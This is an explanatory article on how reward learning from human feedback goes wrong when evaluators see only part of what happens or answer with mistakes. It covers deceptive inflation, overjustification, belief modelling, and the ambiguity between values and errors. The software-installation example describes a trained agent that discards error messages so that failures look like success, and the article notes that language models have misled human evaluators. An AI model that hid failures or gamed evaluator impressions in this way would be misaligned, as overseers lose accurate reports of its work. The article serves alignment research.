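The learner records the result as G(s) − G(s′), but the right-hand side contains only expected returns. If it compares every other sequence with a fixed s′, it assigns each sequence its apparent return plus a constant. More answers make the estimate of this apparent return more precise but no closer to the true return. The derivation assumes that a given state always produces the same observation and that the learner can assign any return to any sequence.

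Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average apparent return. If a real grasp and a hand in front of the ball look the same, they get the same apparent return, so training doesn't favor the real grasp, which is harder to learn.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls below its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Both definitions below compare a policy with a reference policy, using averages over the sequences each produces.

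- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error but a lower true return.

Overjustification leaves the respondent better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

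The main theorem applies when a given state always produces the same observation and the learner has unlimited answers. If the learner then selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that looks worse.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent return minus true return. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal policy but a lower true return, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. The selected policy must therefore cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

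In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the respondent reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages, which makes a failure worth −6 because the respondent dislikes hidden failures slightly more. A success appears in the log with or without this command. After a hidden failure, the log shows nothing beyond the driver installation, the same as if the agent had stopped there.

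Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that a respondent who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. The respondent then values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 (the agent stopped) and −5 (drivers plus a hidden failure). A failure that appears in the log gives a total of −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 units better to the respondent, although it is actually 1 unit worse.

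The table shows average returns for this case and a second one, in which CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time and the respondent is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
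| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the learner selects the policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop, but stopping looks suspicious. The learner instead selects an installation that will probably fail with visible errors, because those errors prove the agent isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, and it leaves the respondent 3.5 units worse off.

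In the first case, more suspicion would have helped only if the respondent had been much more suspicious. Hiding errors looks better to the respondent than showing them as long as they think there is less than a five-in-six chance that a log showing no errors conceals a failure. Even someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent still rewards hiding errors.

The respondent's belief in the first case was not unreasonable before training, but training made it false. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a silent log always means failure. A respondent who knew this would value the policy at 3.0, its true return. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that apparent and true average returns match if the respondent knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. They consider these conditions unrealistic.

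Even a respondent who understands the problem may be unable to fix it through their answers. Suppose outcomes B and C look identical, A looks different, and C is the best. One action always leads to A and another always leads to B. A third usually leads to C but occasionally to A. If the respondent's answers favour the appearance that B and C share, the agent takes the action that leads to B, because it produces that appearance every time. If the answers favour A, the agent takes the action that always leads to A. No pattern of answers makes the third action the agent's unique choice.

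The argument also covers direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The installation examples are tiny, and the paper tests them with simulated respondents, so they show how the failure works but not how often it happens. Other researchers have since found language models that came to mislead human evaluators. Users can also miss more of what agents do when the agents work for a long time without supervision. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent never brought to the user's attention, along with the evidence for them.

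### When the learner knows what respondents can see

A better learner could account for the respondent's limited view. If it has an exact model of what the respondent believes after every possible observation, it can search for a reward function that would explain their answers given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the true return function up to an added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. In other cases, several return functions fit all possible answers equally well.

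Two return functions lead to identical answers if the difference between them averages out to zero, or to the same constant, under the respondent's belief for every observation. The paper calls the differences that remain possible the ambiguity, and writes it as

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

Here **B** maps returns to the respondent's expected returns, and ker **B** contains every return function whose expected value is zero whatever the respondent sees. **Γ** maps rewards for states to returns for sequences, so im **Γ** contains every return function that state rewards can produce. The true returns are identifiable, up to the constant, when the zero function is the only function in both sets.

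The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation is worth 10 and produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. If the respondent considers the two cases equally likely, their answers show only that the two rewards average 10. Rewards of 0 for success with errors showing and 20 for success with errors hidden fit the answers just as well. If CUDA installs half the time, a learner that happens to settle on those rewards will value the policy that hides errors at 8 and the policy that shows them at −1.5. It will choose to hide errors even though its model of the respondent's beliefs is perfect.

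In the paper's other example, the learner can work out the missing return. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so a silent log could mean that the agent installed NumPy or that it stopped after Python. The respondent's judgement of the silent log again reveals only an average of the returns for these two possibilities. But every state the agent passes through when it stops also appears in other sequences that the respondent can identify with certainty. The learner can use those sequences to calculate the return for stopping, and then solve for the return for installing NumPy. For example, suppose that stopping adds nothing and the respondent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that NumPy was installed. If the silent log appears to add 0.5, then installing NumPy must add 5.

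The two cases differ in whether the respondent's other answers contain independent information about the outcomes the respondent confuses. In the CUDA case, the two kinds of success always come in the same mixture, so no further comparison can separate them. Timing can sometimes provide the missing information. In another of the paper's examples, two states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time before something recognisable happens, and this difference is enough to determine the reward of each.

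Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four simulated settings of the installation examples. The standard learner chose a suboptimal action in all four. The learner with the correct belief model chose the best action in three. The answers left an ambiguity in the setting where it failed and in one where it succeeded, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the answers lead to worse policies than ignoring the respondent's limited view. A designer therefore needs to know whether an ambiguity remains before relying on the correct belief model.

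When the answers leave no ambiguity about the returns, the method tolerates small mistakes in the assumed beliefs. The error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, though the multiplier can be large. Obtaining the beliefs in the first place is a harder problem, because the model must include a probability for every sequence of states that could be behind each observation, and people don't think about complex environments in that much detail.

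### Modelling what respondents notice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with a short list of features. Each feature has a strength, and the respondent's evaluation is the sum of the strengths they perceive, weighted by how much they like each feature. For children's stories, the features might be rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. In their example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

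| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The learner can now predict how much she would enjoy any other story.

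In a second example, someone reviewing blocks of computer code falsely believes that one block is secure because they miss its vulnerability. If they don't notice a vulnerability in any other block either, their ratings don't show how they feel about vulnerabilities. A learner could give vulnerabilities a positive weight and still match every rating. Adding one block with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

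In general, the perceived features of the examples must be varied enough that the learner can construct the true features of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Lang and Forré call a belief model that meets this condition complete. Respondents don't have to judge every example correctly, but the learner needs an accurate account of what they perceived in each one. In the code example, the reviewer missed the first vulnerability. If the learner treats the reviewer as having seen it and not minded, it will draw the wrong conclusion.

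Prior knowledge about values can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré show this with a simplified version of the grasping problem, in which a hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The respondent sees the grid from below, so they can tell which column the hand is in but not always which row. Some pairs of mirror-image positions look the same to them and seem equally likely. If pressing earned a reward of 1 in one position and −1 in the other, the two would cancel in every answer, so the learner cannot exclude this possibility from the answers alone. If it assumes that people don't care whether the scene is mirrored, the two positions must have equal rewards, which removes the ambiguity.

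This approach needs less detail than a probability for every sequence, but it adds assumptions. The learner must be given the features, their true strengths, and the respondent's perception of them, and values must be a weighted sum of the feature strengths. Most of the analysis also assumes that the respondent gives numerical ratings instead of choices. Lang and Forré prove that the learner doesn't need the exact belief model if it has a complete one, meaning one that can represent everything the exact model can. They suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model for this, perhaps with a prompt to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would. They haven't tested the idea, and they call reproducing human beliefs its most speculative part.

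Learners can also have incomplete information. A language model has access to a user's words and clicks but not to the user's goals or how they interpreted a reply. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has the learner track the probabilities of such hidden states and use those probabilities to predict reward, so it can distinguish between situations that look the same now but have different histories. The paper bounds how much errors in the learner's own beliefs can affect the reward it infers.

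### Beliefs about what happens next

Respondents can see everything in a clip and still disagree about where it leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps in another direction. Two people with this same goal can choose differently, because one who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, while one who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, prefers A.

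The usual model of how people choose between clips adds up the rewards within each clip and leaves out what people expect to happen afterwards. An alternative scores a clip by how good its actions are compared with the best available ones, but it assumes that the respondent understands the environment correctly. For example, if a respondent wrongly believes that a grid wraps around at its edges, a learner with a correct model of the grid will infer that the respondent values being at the left edge.

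Marklund and Van Roy propose a third score:

score = rewards within the clip + V(final state)

V is the respondent's estimate of how good the future will be from the end of a clip. The learner fits V and the rewards separately, so the mistaken belief about the grid distorts V but leaves the rewards correct. According to the paper's theorem, this works even if the respondent's picture of the future is badly wrong, provided they apply the same picture to every clip and believe that where a clip ends has no permanent effect on the future. The theorem doesn't cover someone whose picture of the future changes from clip to clip.

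A learner can also infer the wrong values when the respondent's beliefs are true. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine Alice, an adult with an AI assistant, choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but chose them to be healthy, she would be happier with a healthier ice cream.

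They give a small example in which confusing the two leads to the worst possible result. An agent waits for an opportunity, which comes after 15 steps on average. It then spends one step preparing, which loses 1, and one step at the goal, which gains 20, before waiting again. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. The agent can also stay in the preparation state as long as it likes, losing 1 per step.

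People who compare single steps will favour moving into the preparation state because they know what it leads to. The paper proves that with enough of these comparisons, the usual model learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward. With the numbers above, waiting gets 0, preparing 16.8 and the goal 18.9. Under this learned reward, preparing forever earns 16.8 per step and completing the cycle earns 2.1, so the agent prepares forever. Its true return is −1 per step, the lowest possible. If the goal is valuable and rare enough, even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect. The theorem covers only this three-state environment, but the researchers expect the same problem wherever the best outcomes are rare and a promising intermediate state is easy to stay in.

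*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that solve problems step by step. People can prefer an unfinished solution that has earned no reward yet because they imagine how it will continue. If they expect it to go badly, their preference may reverse.

People's expectations also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Suppose a shortcut along a cliff is worth 10 if the agent stays on the path and −50 if it falls, while a safe detour is worth 6. A respondent who expects the agent never to fall should prefer the shortcut. But if the trained agent falls 10 per cent of the time, the shortcut is worth only 4 on average, and the respondent has taught the agent to take the worse route.

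*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake and tests whether such beliefs affect answers. In a study with human participants, the researchers used priming, which means giving people a particular impression beforehand, to change what they believed about an agent's capabilities. The participants' preferences also changed by a statistically significant amount, though statistical significance alone doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The researchers think the study also points to ways of making respondents' beliefs about an agent's capabilities more accurate.

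The paper also defines an ideal set of beliefs about an agent's abilities and analyses how departures from it affect the trained agent's expected return. To use this result, a designer would have to tell respondents how capable the agent will be after training. Nobody knows this for certain when the questions are asked, and it depends partly on the answers. *SP3O* (2026) requires less foresight because its response model assumes that people understand what tends to happen under the policy they are currently evaluating, but not that they know how the whole environment works or what a perfect agent would do in it.

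## Why answers alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The corrections for false beliefs work only if the learner already has an account of how people arrive at their answers. Without further assumptions, it can't infer both that account and people's values from the answers alone, even if it has unlimited answers and can predict perfectly what people will say next.

### A utility function that fits every answer

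Suppose a learner doesn't know whether people value cake or death. People answer "cake" when it asks a dull question, but "death" when it words the question seductively enough. Most observers would conclude that the seductive wording had misled people into a mistake.

A face-value learner can't conclude this. The contradiction would leave it with no hypotheses if they were about cake and death alone. But if its candidate utility functions can also depend on the circumstances, one of them fits both answers:

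| | The person gets cake | The person gets death |
|---|---|---|
| The learner asked the dull question | 1 | 0 |
| The learner asked the seductive question | 0 | 1 |

This function treats the question's wording as part of what people value. Under it, they want cake if they heard the dull question and death if they heard the seductive one. If death is easier to supply, the learner also has a reason to ask the seductive question.

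A learner can treat any record of answers as an accurate record of the person's values by assigning 1 to whatever the person chose in those exact circumstances and 0 to everything else. No answer can refute this interpretation, because the person would have to answer in two ways in exactly the same circumstances, and no two moments are exactly alike. For example, if a person answers a seductive question, is then asked "Did you really mean that?" and says no, the learner can assign separate values to cases in which a second question follows the seductive one.

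A learner can get around a ban on utility functions that mention its questions. A spoken question is also a pattern of vibrations in the air, so the learner can use a function in which people value death whenever the air vibrates in that pattern. Armstrong describes a similar trick in the discussion below the essay *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). A learner forces heroin on someone, who then wants more. The learner can conclude that people like heroin whenever some unrelated event X happens, where X happens only when the learner forces the drug on them.

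He also imagines a person who is ordered at gunpoint to report that they are maximally happy. A sensible model of people implies that this person is lying, but a model in which people never make mistakes implies that they really like being threatened in this way.

Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, two other alignment researchers, objected that nobody would build such a learner. In the usual design, a person's values are fixed before the learner acts, and the person's answers are effects of those values. In Taylor's example, the learner assigns a 40 per cent probability to someone liking heroin. The drug is worth 5 to them if they like it and −5 if they don't, and the learner's model has them reporting their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, drugged or not. Giving them heroin has an expected value of −1 and yields no extra information, so the learner does not give it to them.

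This addresses the worry about manipulation better than the worry about inference. If the person has somehow taken heroin and then says they like it, Taylor's learner raises the probability that they do to 73 per cent, because its response model doesn't allow for the drug's effect on the answer. A fixed preference can also be conditional, as in "likes heroin if X happens". Taylor agreed that a wider range of hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who likes apples behaves the same way as someone who dislikes them but irrationally acts as if they liked them.

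### Inferring the mistakes as well

A more flexible learner could drop the assumption that people are always right and infer their mistakes together with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse a general version of this task in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the learner knows a person's whole policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, including how they answer every possible query. The learner therefore has nothing left to observe.

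The learner has to split the person's policy π into a reward function R, with values from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

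Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it shows that even a complete record of someone's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Bayesian updating doesn't help. If a learner initially considers one compatible pair of planner and reward function three times as likely as another, it will still do so after a million answers, because both pairs predicted every answer with certainty.

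Other ambiguities in value learning are milder. An unknown constant added to the reward is harmless, and watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can resolve many of the others. More environments don't help when the agent may be irrational, because it can be irrational in a different way in each one.

Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even though the learner has far more information than a real one could.

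### Four explanations of two answers

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that exist for any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because they fit the behaviour without giving any insight into it.

Suppose someone chooses salad over chips when asked what they would like for lunch tomorrow, but chooses chips the next day when asked what they would like right now. The table shows the three degenerate explanations for these choices and a fourth that many people would find natural.

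| Planner | Reward function | What the learner should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: gives these two answers whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: picks the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each option the person chose, 0 for the others | Salad when they plan ahead, chips when they are hungry |
| Anti-greedy: picks the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each option the person chose, 0 for the others | Chips when they plan ahead, salad when they are hungry |
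| Weak-willed: picks the best option in advance, but gives in to chips on the day | 1 for salad, 0 for chips | Salad both times |

All four explanations predict both answers perfectly. They differ only in what they imply would be good for the person, which is what the learner needs to know. The greedy explanation uses the face-value learner's method, assigning 1 to whatever the person chose.

A reversed reward function, like the one in the third explanation, can be part of a sensible story even if it looks perverse. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is an unlikely hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, so the better hand wins the money. She may want to win, and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win,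 and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Alice is rational in both stories, given her estimate of Bob's hand, but she makes that estimate differently in each.

### How much can the learner lose?

Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which studies agents that observe a distorted version of their true reward. According to this bound, for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

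To prove this, Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 and match each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. If every distortion is possible, both fit the same observations. Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 9 under R, the worst earns 1, and the agent earns G. The agent's regret under R is 9 − G. Under the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 9, while the agent earns 10 − G, so its regret is G − 1. The two regrets always add up to 8, the largest possible regret, so no agent can get both below 4. An agent that earns 5 under R has a regret of 4 under both reward functions, while one that earns 8 has a regret of 1 under R and 7 under the mirror image.

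The bound describes the worst case, not how likely it is. A learner may well choose the right reward function and do very well. A designer with good reason to think R far more likely than its mirror image can also bet on R. The proof requires every reward function and every distortion to be possible. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because, under those conditions, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one.

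Some restrictions on the errors leave the agent almost as badly off, because it still can't find out where the errors are. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states have false rewards. An agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence visits every state and settles on the one that seems best. But the observations also fit a world in which this state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked worst has the highest. With 100 doubtful states, the agent can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step.

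### Why simpler explanations are not safer

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this principle doesn't let the learner separate values from mistakes. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

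No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that produces the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this lower limit, because a program can build each of them from the policy in a few instructions. The indifferent planner, for example, ignores its input and returns the policy.

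A similar argument shows that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Any compatible pair produces the same behaviour when both parts are reversed, so that the planner seeks what it used to avoid and the rewards change sign. Describing the reversed pair takes only a short extra instruction, so it is barely more complex than the original.

These steps are proofs if the programming language can express the necessary instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add no more than a constant c to the length of a program. They leave how small c should be to intuition, so they describe the results as semi-formal. A programmer could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair requires an enormous program, and Occam's razor would then select the correct pair. Complexities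 in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a natural programming language for measuring complexity.

In reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer criticised a draft of the paper for saying too little about the size of these constants. They matter because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program. If reversing a reasonable pair takes ten extra bits, the prior favours the original by about 1,000 to 1. But this margin depends on the language the programs are written in. A language whose basic search instruction looks for the lowest value instead of the highest could favour the reversed pair just as strongly.

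The argument's last step is the least secure. It holds that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor actively favours the wrong explanations. The same reviewer found this assumption unjustified in the draft but was convinced by the response. The later version of the paper states it as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support:

- A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and the pair would have to reproduce that difference as a bias.
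- People disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and within them, and even one person's view can depend on the order of the questions. A reasonable pair therefore contains choices that the policy doesn't determine.
- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

The reasonable pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If human behaviour really comes from goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for it might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to generate the policy from the reasonable pair first. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex doesn't rule this out, since the policy is complex too.

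In physics, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together produce everything that happens, much as goals and mistakes together produce a policy. A degenerate physical theory could have an empty initial state and a single law that lists every event. If Occam's razor lets physicists reject this theory, it might also let a value learner reject degenerate accounts of a policy. But physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas the learner can already predict the policy, and dividing it into goals and mistakes doesn't improve those predictions. The comparison does weaken the conjecture that the reasonable pair of goals and mistakes isn't the simplest. But even if it is, a short added instruction reverses it, so the reversed pair is almost as simple.

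Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, with small adjustments, the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest when the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a learner could satisfy this rule by explaining half of the person's choices with the indifferent planner and the other half with the greedy one.

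### Asking people which answers were mistakes

The essay *Normative assumptions* explains that if behaviour doesn't reveal which answers are mistakes, asking people to identify them starts a regress. When people label statements in a database as lies or errors, their labels are also answers, and they can lie or err in those too. Someone who says "I am not racist" can add "I am telling the truth in the previous statement", but the second claim is no more reliable than the first. If other people do the labelling, the learner has to rely on their biased judgments to identify the respondent's biases.

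In the theorem, a statement about an earlier answer is part of the policy, so the indifferent planner can produce it like any other behaviour. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends this to the policies of all humans and everything they have written. A learner can predict every sentence in a psychology textbook and still treat them all as human behaviour, just as a listener can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it.

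The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a version of this procedure in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, using six rules of rational choice. One rule, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C. Another requires someone who picks an option from a set of three to still pick it when one of the others is removed. Participants could let a rule make some of their choices between lotteries, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent wanted the rules to do so, compared with about 10 per cent for deliberately unappealing opposites, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example.

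People then made their own choices between lotteries, and those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or keep both. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both.

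A learner would need a further judgement to interpret these results. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the final decisions better reflect what people want to express, because people had more information by then. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The answers of people who left the conflict in place are especially hard to interpret, since those people may have stood by their choices or failed to understand the problem.

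Which rule people broke also matters. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found robust evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the two described above. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about removing an option, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that the other rules are harder to understand, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out. Earlier studies had found that people continue to break one of those rules, independence, after hearing arguments for it. That could mean that they reject the rule or that they haven't understood it, so their response to the arguments doesn't separate values from mistakes either.

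The questioning may also change people's views. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two experimental ways to find out whether people regard their violations as mistakes, and notes that both involve some form of "education" or "preaching".

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

To escape the regress, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which favour some compatible pairs over others. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observation alone.

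*Normative assumptions* illustrates the idea with anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one, even if the number is irrelevant. Almost everyone agrees that this is a bias. In a second version of the story, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers offer more. In a third, the buyers also know that the exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world.

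In each version, something other than the product changes the price people offer. The essay classifies the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The second and third versions are thought experiments, but they show that the judgement depends on what people think should matter to a buyer. They think public humiliation should matter and a random number shouldn't. Similarly, nobody considers it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because people accept that what someone wants to eat depends on the time of day.

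A reply to the essay applies this to money pumps, a standard demonstration of irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can keep swapping until they have no money left. But if they enjoy going round in circles, they are paying for entertainment. Observers reject this explanation because they don't think people care about going round in circles, a belief they didn't get from the record of swaps.

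The same kind of assumption excludes the utility function for cake and death. A designer can stipulate that people don't value the wording of a question for its own sake, which makes one of the two answers a mistake but doesn't settle which one. People might want cake and have been misled by the seductive question, or they might want death and be too embarrassed to say so when the question is dull. The designer needs a second assumption, that seductive questions mislead people more than dull ones do.

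Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the comparison more forcefully. A choice can express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the AI system's later behaviour, and the paper argues that no amount of behavioural data can show which.

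What a person values may be an ordinary fact about their mind, even if what they ought to value is not. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes this view and treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a problem of inference. A learner with prior information about the person's values and beliefs can calculate which values best explain their behaviour. The theorem is compatible with this approach, but it shows how much the result depends on the prior information. If two explanations fit everything the person does, no amount of behaviour can correct errors in that information.

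Evidence other than a person's behaviour might help. Alice's brain could reveal whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face, just as a poker program's code could reveal how it plays. But labels in code may be misleading, and brains have no labels, so a learner that examines brains still has to assume which internal processes represent goals.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't derive from observed behaviour alone. A designer therefore doesn't have to invent the assumptions from scratch.

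This is also the best reply to the complaint that the theorem has little practical importance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites a game that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov was clearly trying to win, but a parent who beats a young child at chess may have been trying to lose. Observers can tell the cases apart because they know what prize money, reputation and children mean to people. A language model trained on human writing has learned many descriptions of this knowledge and can use them to infer goals. That makes the assumptions easier to obtain, but they still come from people. The model may also apply a word such as "flourishing" differently from how people would in a situation that nobody has written about.

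Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few assumptions are enough. Programmers label a small number of examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and from these the learner forms roughly the right concepts of preference, belief and bias. It can then refine these concepts by treating novels and psychology papers as evidence about people, not just as behaviour to predict.

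In the pessimistic scenario, the labelled examples don't generalise. Some biases may have more in common with preferences than with other biases. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its mechanisms, so moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. The learner would then form categories that match people's judgements on the labelled cases but diverge from them elsewhere. Each correction would help only a little, and a more intelligent learner would do no better, because the categories would be poorly defined.

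The evidence doesn't show which scenario is right. People's agreement about anchoring and threats at gunpoint supports the optimistic one, while their disagreements about the rules of rational choice support the other. The answer may differ from one task to another. Christiano thinks simple assumptions about mistakes have been good enough in narrow domains and could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In those tasks, people want a system that makes better decisions than they do. A perfect model of their behaviour would only reproduce their decisions, including the mistakes, so any improvement has to come from the learner's account of which decisions were mistakes.

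## What happens when the learner misjudges how people answer

Behaviour alone can't show which answers are mistakes, so every learner has to assume a model of how people answer, and that model will never be exactly right. Some wrong assumptions barely affect the values the learner infers, while others reverse them.

### Random and systematic error in numbers

Suppose people value a short reply 0.5 units more than a long one, and the learner uses the standard formula with b = 1. If people answer as the formula predicts, 62.2 per cent choose the short reply. The learner takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.622/0.378), and recovers the gap of 0.5.

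If 30 per cent of the answers are coin flips and the learner doesn't account for this, the share that favours the short reply falls to 58.6 per cent, and the learner infers a gap of 0.35. It underestimates the preference but gets the direction right. It could still get the direction right if 90 per cent of the answers were coin flips, but it would need many more answers to do so reliably.

Finally, suppose nobody flips coins, but respondents give the long reply a hidden bonus of 1, perhaps because length looks like effort. Only 37.8 per cent now choose the short reply, so the learner infers a gap of −0.5.

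| How people answer | Share choosing the short reply | Inferred advantage of the short reply |
|---|---|---|
| As the formula predicts | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 30% coin flips | 58.6% | 0.35 |
| Hidden bonus of 1 for length | 37.8% | −0.50 |
| Bonus and 30% coin flips | 41.4% | −0.35 |

More data makes the last two cases worse. With the bonus and no coin flips, 100 answers give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.9 to −0.1. With 10,000 answers, the interval narrows to −0.54 to −0.46, so the learner becomes nearly certain of the wrong ranking. Calling the ranking wrong is a normative assumption, because if people enjoy long replies, −0.5 is the right answer.

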